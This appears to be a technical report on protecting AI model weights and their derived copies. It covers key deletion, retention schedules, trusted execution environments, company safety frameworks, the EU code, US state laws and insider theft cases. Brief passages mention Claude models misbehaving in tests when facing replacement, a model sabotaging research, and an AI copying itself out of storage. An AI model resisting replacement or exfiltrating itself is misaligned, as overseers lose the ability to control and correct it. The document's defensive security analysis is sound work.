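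- The key service can compute the key again. This happens if it derives every checkpoint's key from one master secret and the step number, as described earlier for training. The developer can avoid the problem by mixing a separate random number into each key and deleting that number. For 2,160 checkpoints, the numbers take up only 69 KB.
- A backup of the key service still contains the key. The deletion is complete only when the last such backup expires.

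Some key services also delay deleting a key. AWS imposes a waiting period during which an authorized user can cancel the deletion. Once the period ends, the deletion is irreversible. The delay protects against mistakes and against a disgruntled employee trying to destroy a model. But during the waiting period, an intruder with enough permissions could cancel the deletion and use the key, so the registry should list the file as pending deletion.

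To delete a checkpoint, the developer should use the registry to find all its descendants, detach the disks and restart the machines that used it, and then destroy the keys. The encrypted data is the same before and after, so inspecting the file doesn't show whether the deletion worked. Once the backups have expired, the developer can check by having an approved program request the key. The request should fail.

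### A retention schedule for the 90-day run

The earlier example run produced 2,160 hourly checkpoints, or 26 PB. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping them all would cost about half a million dollars a month. The schedule below is one way to reduce the checkpoints to a few.

| Copy | Size of each | Keep until | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly checkpoints | 12 TB | 48 hours later | Restart after a crash |
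| One checkpoint a day | 12 TB | 14 days after that | Go back to before a fault that tests caught late |
| One checkpoint a week | 12 TB | The model's release | Go back further, or post-train an earlier version |
| Evaluation copies | 2 TB | The end of the evaluation | None, since a program can remake them |
| Last pretraining checkpoint | 12 TB | The next model's release | Continue training or start new fine-tunes |
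| Weights from days 22, 45 and 67 | 2 TB | One year after release | Find out when a fault or backdoor appeared |
| Released weights | 2 TB | No end date | Reproduce results, investigate incidents, restore access |

This schedule keeps at most about 72 checkpoints, or 860 TB, during training. After release it keeps five files totaling 20 TB, less than 0.1 percent of the original archive. The three mid-run files can be stored without the optimizer state, and they let an investigator narrow the start of a fault to a period of about 22 days.

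Deleting the other checkpoints doesn't make the remaining files less valuable to a thief, and the file from day 67 may be nearly as capable as the last one. It does leave staff with only five files to watch, and fewer keys and programs to control. The key service can carry out the deletion schedule by destroying each key on its date, as long as a named person can suspend the schedule. For example, a security team that discovers an intrusion in the training cluster may need the checkpoints due for deletion that night.

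### Why developers keep retired models

Training again on the same data would produce a different model, so only the original weights can reproduce a published result. Incident investigators also need the original weights. If a user reports that a model gave dangerous advice last spring, investigators have to run the version that gave it, with the same quantization and any adapter it used. The archive can hold the 16-bit weights, the adapter, the conversion program and the hash of the quantized copy, so that investigators can remake the copy and check it against the hash.

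In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its stated reasons are to allow research on past models and to be able to offer them again. It also mentions users' attachment to particular models, tests in which some Claude models misbehaved when facing replacement, and, most speculatively, the models' own welfare.

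The promise covers unreleased models, which could include helpful-only versions. It is compatible with the schedule above because it does not cover training checkpoints.

Storing a model's weights is much cheaper than keeping the model in service. At 2 cents per gigabyte, storing the example model costs about $40 a month. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise this for other models, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models served. An archived model is also cheaper to secure because it can stay encrypted and offline, while a served model sits unencrypted in the memory of inference machines.

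A contributor to *On model weight preservation*, an online discussion of Anthropic's preservation commitment, argues that keeping the weights of a sufficiently dangerous AI could be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or the AI could copy itself out. Another contributor proposes keeping such weights in isolated offline storage, the way governments keep smallpox samples. Offline storage removes most of the network risk, but its security still depends on the people who guard it. If a model's release would be catastrophic, its developer would have to weigh the research value of keeping the weights against a risk that lasts as long as the file exists, and a public promise to keep everything makes that decision harder.

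A company's promise to preserve weights also ends if the company shuts down. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi suggests committing to hand the weights to someone else if releasing them is not yet safe. Otherwise, a bankrupt developer's creditors might treat the weights as an asset to sell. A developer could name a successor in advance and decide who would receive the shares of the master secret.

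For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when someone needs the weights. This suits archives, which may be needed only a few times a year. However, TEEs and the certificates behind them go out of date. By 2040, a key that only a 2026 processor can obtain may be unreachable, and a 2026 inference program will have known flaws. Every few years, the developer should move the archive to current hardware, test that it can be restored, and take the old program off the approved list.

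### When an old model needs less protection

RAND notes that securing copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it. Much the same is true of a secret model that is weaker than public ones, because a thief could download something better. Some laws exempt such models, as the next section explains.

The tests described earlier for distilled models can show when an old model has reached this point. The developer compares it with the best downloadable model on each dangerous ability separately, because a model that lags overall may still lead in one subject, especially if someone trained it on hazardous material. Both models should get the latest post-training before the comparison. A thief in 2028 would use 2028 methods on a model from 2025, so scores from its release would be too low.

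An older model can deserve protection even if it is clearly weaker than the current one. Its weights may reveal design choices that the developer still uses, or text from private training data. Jailbreaks developed on one model often work on related models, so a stolen older model could help attackers target the current service. The developer may also still serve adapters built on the older model.

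Reviewing older models once a year is probably enough. A model that passes can move from the strictest protection to ordinary encrypted storage with a short access list. The developer can restore the strictest protection if new methods make the old model more dangerous, but nobody can take back a public copy, so publishing the model is a separate decision.

### Copies on machines the developer does not run

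According to *CloakLM* (2026), training usually happens on tightly controlled machines, but serving copies the finished weights to accelerators in third-party datacenters, where they stay for long periods. Attestation lets the owner send the encrypted weights anywhere and decide later which machine gets the key. Where the key service runs matters more than usual here. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the cloud provider's service the most convenient choice, but it is vulnerable to the policy-edit attack described earlier. A key service on the developer's own machines avoids this attack, though the developer has to build it securely and check attestations correctly.

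The developer can use the key service to end a partner's access, but only if the approved program doesn't keep the key forever. The program can renew its permission every 24 hours and erase the key and the weights if the renewal fails. It has to treat a lost connection as a failed renewal, since a dishonest host could otherwise cut the network to keep the model running.

| Holder | Suitable arrangement | Main remaining weakness |
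|---|---|---|
| Cloud partner | Encrypted weights, developer's own key service, daily renewal | The partner's staff control the building |
| On-premises customer | The same, limited to less dangerous models | The customer can attack the hardware undisturbed |
| Government tester on an isolated network | Encrypted drives by courier, one model's key in a local key service | The developer can't withdraw the key remotely |
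| Outside evaluator | Evaluator's tests run in the developer's enclave | Answers and activations that leave the enclave |

It is usually best not to send evaluators a copy, since double-blind tests in enclaves already work for prompts and answers. If an evaluator must host the model, the developer should apply the same limits as for helpful-only versions, including a date on which the key service stops responding. An expiry date is weaker at an isolated government site, because the site may control the clock that the program reads.

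For customers whose GPUs have no TEE, *Amulet* (2025) describes a design that runs on users' own devices. After the usual attestation and key release, the device's CPU TEE scrambles the weights so that an ordinary GPU can compute with them, and masks the data it sends to that GPU. Models on such devices are far smaller than frontier models, so the design is little evidence that the approach would work for a trillion weights. Buyers should also check whether a "private" system hides the model's weights, the customer's inputs or both. Li and colleagues point out that Slalom, a 2019 design, hides the inputs from the GPU but not the weights.

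### What the owner must still trust

Attestation shifts the owner's trust from the host's administrators to the chipmaker, which must keep its signing keys secret and measure code correctly, and to whoever wrote, reviewed and built the approved program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that a cloud provider's staff may be able to shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a service even if they can't log in to it. Outsiders find it hard to check a provider's limits on its staff, although a third party has reviewed Amazon's.

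The largest gap is physical access. Allen and colleagues observe that TEE makers have favored low overhead over resistance to physical attack, and describe the main cloud products as collaborations between chipmakers and cloud operators. A model owner who uses these products is therefore also trusting the operator's physical security. That is reasonable with a large cloud company, which would lose a lot of business if its technicians stole a model, but much less so with an on-premises customer, who owns the building and may have a motive to open the server. The attacks on processor memory described earlier require only physical access to the server.

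Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection on accelerators for covered models, which could include a chip that erases its secrets when it detects an attack. Current commercial hardware doesn't offer this, so a developer shouldn't send a covered model to a customer's own building. The draft standard starts with requirements that take years to prepare, and none of its ten groups of controls deals specifically with backups or the disposal of storage media. Until a later version covers these, a developer aiming for SL5 will need to take the rules from existing high-security baselines.

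## Where companies, standards and laws draw the line

Few published rules mention training checkpoints, quantized copies or saved activations. Most refer to "model weights" and leave the developer to decide which files that includes. Anyone checking whether a company complies has to work out which copies the rules cover, which attackers it must withstand, and whether hardware isolation is required or only encouraged.

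### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Changes to Anthropic's policy are the easiest to track, because Anthropic publishes each version with a record of what changed. The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which differ from RAND's Security Levels. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the first use of ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the ASL-3 security standard to withstand attackers including criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programs that attack many targets at once with known methods. It excluded state programs that target Anthropic specifically, as well as about ten other groups with state-level resources.

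A footnote limited Anthropic's promise on employees. The company undertook to guard against "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, but not against "sophisticated" ones, defined as anyone who "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill.

Under this definition, the standard covers fewer people as a company lets more staff use machines that hold derived copies. Training clusters, evaluation servers and interpretability machines all process weights, so every researcher who can request time on them falls outside the standard. Suppose a company has 3,000 staff, and 200 can request access to the machines that hold its released model. The standard covers the other 2,800. If the company lets another 1,000 people use an evaluation cluster that holds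 merged checkpoints, the standard covers only 1,800, and the company still complies even though the risk of theft has gone up.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons for the exclusion. The weapons scenario behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought that a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past the safeguards on almost any request) was more likely than theft to cause this, and that few employees could steal a model. At the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic worried mainly about sabotage by the model itself, which usually requires no theft. One insider can publish a stolen model for anyone to download, which weakens the first argument. An employee of one of Mistral's customers did this with the Miqu model.

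Version 2.2 covered some unreleased models, because its conditions applied to storing a model as well as to deploying one. If Anthropic could not meet ASL-3 at once, it could hold the weights in an isolated network built only for that purpose or, as a last resort, delete them. It also committed to comparing each model in pretraining with the existing model that required ASL-3, and to pausing the run if the new model matched that model's capabilities before the required security was in place. Late checkpoints therefore came under the standard, although the security section names no particular kinds of copy. That section calls for encryption and for giving as few people as possible access to weights, but not for TEEs.

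An older plan goes further on research access. In October 2024 Anthropic listed controls it intended to build for ASL-3, including research tools that give no direct access to weights, approval by more than one person for temporary access, and fake model weights as bait for intruders. The list is non-binding, but Anthropic (2026) still publishes it beside the policy.

### The dispute over cloud partners

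Claude also runs on machines owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which build competing models. Critics argued that Anthropic was breaking its own policy by running Claude there. Version 2.2 of the policy counts corporate espionage teams among the attackers to defend against, and requires Anthropic to document how its models meet the standard in a partner's environment. The critics did not believe that Anthropic's safeguards would stop a senior executive at a cloud company who decided to copy Claude and had staff open an inference server and read the weights from its memory.

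An Anthropic employee replied that the May 2025 update had put this threat out of scope. The critics answered that the heads of rival companies would then count as "sophisticated insiders" merely because Anthropic rents computers from those companies, and that few readers would guess this from the policy.

In another reply, a writer on Anthropic's side drew the line differently, saying that partner staff who can physically reach the machines but have no authorized access to weights are in scope, and that Anthropic was well protected against them. The writer described this as an impression, since the decision belonged to others, and added that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an out-of-scope person as a security incident.

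The two sides disagree partly because the relevant facts are not public. Outsiders do not know how many people at each partner have authorized access, or what would stop other staff from tampering with a server. The attacks on processor memory described earlier suggest that current TEEs would not stop a determined owner of the building. One participant thought a cloud company would lose far more from being caught than it could gain, but whether that deters the company depends on how likely it is to be caught. A reviewer should ask Anthropic how many partner staff have authorized access, and whether that number includes executives.

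### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. The company itself plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 security protections, and stronger protection appears mainly among the recommendations. Under these, a developer would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" if its model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or could automate AI research. RAND's SL4 requires TEEs, so this amounts to recommending hardware isolation. Anthropic adds that it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

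The recommendations also reverse the position on insiders. Once a model can automate AI research, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue that even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" could not use it to cause a catastrophe. These insiders include the chief executive and people who use internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public service, such as a helpful-only model. However, companies that all follow a credible safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, the executive in the critics' example would no longer count as an attacker.

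Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the safeguards on each model it covers. The report must cover every publicly deployed model. It must cover an internal model only if that model could pose much greater risks than those already reported, either from serious misalignment (the model pursuing harmful goals of its own) or from automated research. Biological risk alone would therefore not require Anthropic to include an internal version trained on hazardous biology to test what an attacker could do. A checkpoint that nobody uses for internal work does not count as "deployed". Anthropic may include such models voluntarily.

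The rule covers some unreleased models. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* reported that the latest Risk Report described an internal model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Version 3.4 of the policy does not mention saved checkpoints, adapters, quantized copies or activations, so readers can't tell from it whether Anthropic protects these files as strictly as the models it deploys.

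### Anthropic's work on isolation

Anthropic describes its plans for stronger isolation in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals there are public targets that the company may change, not commitments.

Anthropic has considered protecting models throughout research and development, according to *Previous goals* (2026), its archive of past versions. In February 2026 its list of candidate security projects included a feasibility study of "full adoption of confidential compute during the entire lifecycle of model R&D" and a pilot in which staff would access models only through an interface, even for research and training. Anthropic had promised to start between one and three projects. In April it chose two others, a small mock-up of a highly secure research environment and a method for proving that an answer came from a particular set of weights.

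The mock-up was meant to show how much isolated networks would reduce productivity. In May Anthropic postponed the first phase by four and a half months to work on more immediate security improvements. It also said that early discussions had made it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

By October 19 the company was more positive. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, though it had done little on physical security. It had listed the controls it would need and started putting them into production, and it planned to move inference systems into isolated environments soon.

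The roadmap starts with inference, as do the published designs for confidential computing, and gives no date for isolating training, fine-tuning or interpretability work. A separate goal, due in January 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by people or models. These records could support the kind of registry described earlier if they include the files that each job writes. A broader goal, with a target date of July 2027, is to harden internal systems against theft and tampering.

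On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. An EconoTimes story on the delay, linked from the outlet's *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), mentions a 14-day wait before Anthropic's researchers can use a newly trained frontier model. The delay gives the company more time before the next checkpoints exist, but does not affect who can read the current ones.

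### Other developers' frameworks

The other large developers have published similar frameworks and revise them often, so a reviewer should check which version is in force. The versions described here date from 2025 unless the text gives another year.

Companies plan for different attackers. In August, xAI set a goal of stopping theft by "a motivated non-state actor", which leaves out government hackers. Microsoft's February framework calls for protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders once a model has high-risk abilities, and against more advanced attackers if the risk is critical. Google DeepMind's September framework matches its capability thresholds to RAND's security levels, with the strictest for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's April framework requires a "High" standard of security controls once a model reaches its first danger threshold. Meta's February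 framework limits access to the riskiest models to a small group of staff and calls for protection against hacking as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable.

None of the five includes adapters, optimizer states, quantized copies or saved activations among the files to protect. OpenAI comes closest to a rule for derived copies. Its framework calls for testing distilled models and incremental updates if they turn out to be unexpectedly capable. A distilled model that performs as expected does not trigger a new assessment.

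The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, defined its own security levels. One of the lower levels called for locking down the storage of models and checkpoints, and the top level was built on confidential computing. In 2025 the company replaced these levels with references to RAND's scale. That makes its targets easier to compare with other companies', but readers have to look up RAND's scale to see which controls they involve.

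Microsoft expects models with critical risks to need hardened workstations and physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. The bandwidth limit resembles the outbound cap in the draft SL5 standard and would have the same weakness with small copies. In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI argued that the industry should extend confidential computing to AI accelerators, so that weights stay encrypted until they reach an approved chip. OpenAI called for research and investment in this but did not make it a condition for training or releasing a model.

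### The Security Levels that companies have reached

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal's account of the report, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026), attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the US National Security Council and has researched security at both companies, told the newspaper on the record that neither was fully at SL3. ynet's account, *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), gives the same range.

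Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is fair, since an outsider may miss controls that a company keeps secret, and Reuters could not independently confirm the report. But Anthropic had already conceded much of the report's substance. In its August 2026 Risk Report, as Faisal describes it, the company judged its protection of models at or above the level of Claude Opus 4 to be inadequate. It said that sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, were "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer met that standard.

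Unlike SL3, ASL-3 excludes threats from insiders with access to weights, so a company could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3.

The rating is consistent with Thiergart's May 2025 estimate and with the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which puts frontier companies at broadly SL3. The newsletter also mentions that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023.

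None of these accounts specifies which copies the rating covers. EconoTimes points out that the level applies to the companies, not to particular models. A company could protect its released weights at SL3 while its evaluation cluster meets only SL2. Its true level would then be SL2, because a thief could target the cluster instead. A reviewer given a single figure should ask for the level of the least protected system that can read a covered model.

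Rosen told the Financial Times that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening controls on suppliers and reducing employees' access (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These steps could slow the companies' work. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the labs could do far more and "should frankly be required to". RAND thanks Neuberger and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, in its 2024 report, so some of the people now debating the ratings helped shape the scale.

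### Voluntary standards

RAND's scale has no legal force, but companies and journalists use it as the common measure. Its storage benchmark and limits on staff access apply to any copy of the weights, so they cover checkpoints, fine-tunes and quantized copies without naming them. The scale first requires trusted execution environments at SL4, but RAND encourages developers to adopt confidential computing before that level and makes this one of the report's main recommendations.

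The scale is less clear about files that are not weights. Saved activations can reveal a layer's exact weights, but they aren't a copy of the model in the ordinary sense, and a company could meet the storage benchmark without counting them. It could also leave out a student model and the saved answers that model learned from.

The draft SL5 standard applies model by model. Every use of a covered model's weights requires hardware isolation, but each developer sets the capability threshold that determines which models are covered. The threshold is the most important number in the standard, and developers have a reason to set it high, because doing so can keep most of their research outside the Weight Enclave.

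The draft also protects algorithmic ideas and outputs usable for distillation, but a distilled model is covered only if it passes the threshold itself.

*AI Security Priorities*, the 2026 research agenda by Gekker and colleagues, ranks confidential computing, a form of hardware isolation, fourth in importance. The agenda's call for equivalent protection in fine-tuning is broader than anything in the company frameworks, which rarely distinguish between uses of the weights.

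### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

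The security chapter applies along the "entire model lifecycle". Its detailed controls protect "unreleased model parameters", meaning weights that the public cannot download, including those of a model that people can use only through a website. Under separate Commission guidelines, the lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run, and later development by the same company counts as part of the same model. Together, these texts fairly clearly cover checkpoints, fine-tunes and quantized copies, though they do not list them. Saved activations are not parameters, and the controls do not mention them.

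Each signatory to the code sets its own security goal, which must address insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers it expects. The code does not specify how much access an insider may have. Anthropic has signed the code, but its ASL-3 standard excludes staff with access to weights from the attackers it covers. Whether that satisfies the code depends on what the Commission accepts as an adequate goal.

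The code's controls for parameters include a registry of storage locations, encryption in storage and in transit, and decryption only into temporary memory for legitimate use. Read literally, the decryption rule prohibits the plaintext checkpoints that evaluation systems like ByteDance's write to local disks. Signatories should also use TEEs to protect parameters in use, if feasible. They may replace a listed control with another that meets the same objective. Hardware isolation is therefore the default, but a company can argue for an exception, which makes the code stronger than California's law and weaker than RAND's SL4. A company that claims TEEs are infeasible for training should have to explain why, especially since published tests on Blackwell GPUs show modest overheads within one server.

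The code exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. For example, once a developer publishes the weights of a finished model, the code no longer requires protection for its earlier, weaker checkpoints. The test compares general capabilities, so it is less suited to a fine-tune that trails public models overall but leads them in one dangerous subject. Developers must protect all other models, including retired ones in storage, until they publish the weights or securely delete them.

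### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", which covers all insiders. But the law sets no minimum standard, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. The law does not mention TEEs.

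SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a fine-tune of a covered model is also covered. The law also applies to developers who have only started training such a model, which suggests that checkpoints are covered, although the text does not mention them.

Distilled models usually escape. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a 20-billion-weight student trained on 10 trillion tokens uses about

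6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about 1 percent of the threshold. The student could still reach the ability that made its teacher dangerous. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less computing, and suggests that lawmakers may later want a threshold based on capability.

The proposal is also stricter on theft than California's SB 53, which requires a developer to report unauthorized copying of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Anthropic would count any unauthorized copying of a covered model's weights as such an incident. The difference is large in practice because harm from a stolen checkpoint may appear years later, or investigators may be unable to trace it to the theft.

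New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to developers of about the same size as California's law does, but gives them 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have closed part of the distillation gap by counting a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, so anyone relying on the distillation rule should check the amended text.

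### Which texts cover which copies

In the table, "implied" means that general wording about weights applies to the copy without naming it. The Anthropic column describes version 3.4 of its policy. The entries for the draft SL5 standard apply if the developer has designated the original model as covered.

| Copy or question | Anthropic | RAND's scale | Draft SL5 standard | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
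| Training checkpoints | Not named | Implied | Covered | Implied | Implied |
| Fine-tunes, including helpful-only versions | In Risk Reports only if in internal use and much riskier than reported models | Implied | Covered | Implied | Implied |
| Adapters | Not named | Unclear | Implied | Implied | Unclear |
| Quantized copies | Not named | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Distilled models | Not named | Not named | Only if the student passes the threshold | Only if the student is itself a regulated model | Only above 10²⁶ operations |
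| Saved activations | Not named | Not named | Partly, through rules on research inside the enclave | Not named | Not named |
| Retired models | Not named | Implied, until published | Implied, but no specific rules for backups or disposal | Covered until deleted, published or weaker than a public model | Implied, until published |
| Staff with authorized access to weights | Recommended for the most capable models | Included from SL3 | Included | Included, strength left to the developer | Included |
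| Hardware isolation | Recommended to the industry, through SL4 | Required from SL4 | Required | Required if feasible, or an equivalent | Not mentioned |

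## Choosing what to protect and testing the result

Published rules largely leave each developer to decide which of its copies need the strongest protection. In this section, full protection means that a file stays encrypted outside a TEE and the key service releases its key only to approved programs. Restricted protection means that a file is encrypted and has a short list of named readers. Ordinary protection is what a company gives any commercial file.

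### Four rules for where full protection ends

The simplest rule is to give every file made from a protected model the same protection, as with the registry's inherited labels. This requires no testing, and its mistakes usually lead to too much protection. But a checkpoint from day 40 of a training run is an ancestor of the finished model, so a rule about descendants doesn't cover it unless the developer labels the whole run in advance. The rule also covers descendants that don't need protection. A distilled model that only drafts customer-service replies would need an enclave, and so would everything made from it, which would add expense without improving safety.

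A capability rule gives full protection to any model that crosses a danger threshold. This puts the expense where theft would do the most harm, and it covers a dangerous model whatever its origin. The rule misses files that can't be tested on their own, such as adapters, which need their base model to run, and activation dumps, which aren't models. Test results also depend on how well the testers post-train the model first.

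A developer can also compare each copy with the best publicly available model. Someone who steals a weaker model gains little, because a better one is free. Developers cannot take back published weights, as the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, points out, so this standard never drops. The comparison fails for a fine-tune that beats the public models in one dangerous subject but trails them on average.

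Under the recoverability rule, developers protect any file from which someone could rebuild the protected weights or a useful approximation of them. The rule covers files that don't look like models, such as a dump of a layer's inputs and outputs, and a calculation can often show whether the weights are recoverable. It fails on a distilled model that performs as well as its teacher, because the teacher can't be rebuilt from that file but a thief could use the distilled model instead. Developers should also apply the rule to sets of files, because someone can recover a base model from several merged fine-tunes even when no single one is enough.

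### A decision procedure

Each rule fails on a different kind of copy, so a developer can use descent as the default and the other three to check it:

1. Give full protection to every file from a protected model's training run and every file made from that model.
2. Work out whether someone could rebuild a useful part of the weights from the file, alone or with other files that the same people can read. If so, it keeps full protection and the procedure ends.
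3. If the file can't run alone, test it together with whatever it needs. An adapter needs its base model. If no test is possible, the file keeps full protection.
4. Put the model through the danger tests described earlier for distilled models. If it reaches the threshold in any subject, it keeps full protection.
5. Compare it with the best downloadable model in each dangerous subject. If it does better in any of them, give it restricted protection. Otherwise, ordinary protection is enough.
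6. Record any lower label in the registry, and repeat the tests after further training.

Models that do not descend from a protected one should start at step 4.

The table applies the procedure to eight copies of the one-trillion-weight example model. The example assumes that the finished model passes the developer's threshold for finding and exploiting software flaws, and that no downloadable model does. The early checkpoint was saved on day 9 of 90 and, even after post-training, is weaker than public models in every dangerous subject. The distilled model has 20 billion weights and was trained on the large model's programming answers. It falls short of the threshold but finds more flaws than any downloadable model. The dump holds the inputs and outputs of every linear layer for about 20 pages of text. "Yes" means the rule alone would give the copy full protection.

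| Copy | Descent | Tested capability | Comparison with downloadable models | Recoverability | Result of the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | Only if the label covers the whole run | No | No | No | Ordinary |
| Final pretraining checkpoint | Only if the label covers the whole run | Only if testers post-train it | Only if testers post-train it | Yes, nearly | Full |
| Merged fine-tune | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full |
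| Lone adapter | Yes | No, cannot run alone | No, cannot run alone | No | Full, after testing with its base |
| 4-bit copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, nearly | Full |
| Small distilled model | Yes | No | Yes | No | Restricted |
| Activation dump | Yes | No, nothing to test | No, nothing to test | Yes | Full |
| Version without safety training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full |

All four rules cover the merged fine-tune, the 4-bit copy and the version without safety training. A developer that protects only what it releases could leave all three unprotected.

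The rules conflict on four copies, and a cautious developer and a fast-moving one would treat these differently:

- **Early checkpoint.** A cautious developer would keep the whole run under full protection until it retires the model. This costs little, because the training system writes early and late checkpoints to the same storage. A fast-moving developer would release the early ones to researchers who study how abilities develop. That is defensible if the tests cover several neighboring checkpoints, since scores can dip temporarily.
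- **Lone adapter.** A cautious developer would never let it leave the enclave. A fast-moving one might store it with ordinary encrypted files, reasoning that it is useless without the base. This saves little, because the adapter has to return to the enclave to run.
- **Small distilled model.** A cautious developer would give it an enclave of its own with a low cap on outgoing data. A fast-moving one would follow the procedure and let perhaps 30 engineers work on it freely. The choice depends on how far below the threshold it scored.
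- **Activation dump.** A cautious developer would keep every dump inside the enclave. A fast-moving one might let researchers take out values recorded at a single point in the network, which do not reveal the weights. Neither should let out the dump in the table, which would give a thief the whole model.

### What staff access has led to

Recent insider cases help show which copies would be easiest to take. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI product engineer with hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room to capture discussions of the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. A court filing described by AsiaOne alleges that the engineer also used one of OpenAI's internal AI tools to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The engineer pleaded not guilty, Ifeng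 reported in November 2026.

Five people told reporters that anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that the repository doesn't contain model weights and that the company keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. One person said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

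OpenAI alleges, in a trade secrets case that Apple brought, that a former employee sent more than a hundred files about an unreleased device to personal accounts before returning to Apple (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*). The employee sent some of them on the last working day in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026), and OpenAI learned of it through a forensic investigation that arose from the lawsuit. Apple says it has found no confidential OpenAI information, and the court has made no findings.

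Gekker and colleagues cite firmer evidence, the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including hardware designs and training software, to benefit China.

None of these accounts describes an employee taking weights. The Miqu leak involved weights, but the leaker worked for Mistral's customer. In all the cases, the material was small and the people involved already had legitimate access to the company's offices or files. A 3.9 GB adapter or a 10 GB distilled model fits that pattern much better than a 12 TB checkpoint. The Apple case also suggests that thefts can stay hidden for months, so the lack of known checkpoint thefts is weak evidence that none has happened.

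Colleagues catch some insiders. RAND cites a US Defense Department report that found that in almost 40 percent of cases in which an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. A company that relied on reports from colleagues would miss most of the other cases.

### An order of work

A company that can't do everything at once should reduce the number of people who can read each kind of copy before it perfects the isolation of any one kind. Suppose 120 people can read the released weights, 400 can read the evaluation copies, and 90 can read both, so 430 people can read the model in some form. Moving the released weights into TEEs would leave 400 people with access. Cutting the evaluation list to 40 people instead, 20 of whom can also read the released weights, would leave 140 and require no new hardware.

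The following order puts cheap, broad steps first:

1. **List the copies and delete the ones nobody needs.** Leftover evaluation copies are the obvious place to start.
2. **Move the rest to a few storage systems, encrypt them, and shorten the access lists.** This is where the number of readers falls most.
3. **Require two people to change the key service's policy, and remove retired programs from it.** This costs almost nothing, and every later step relies on the policy.
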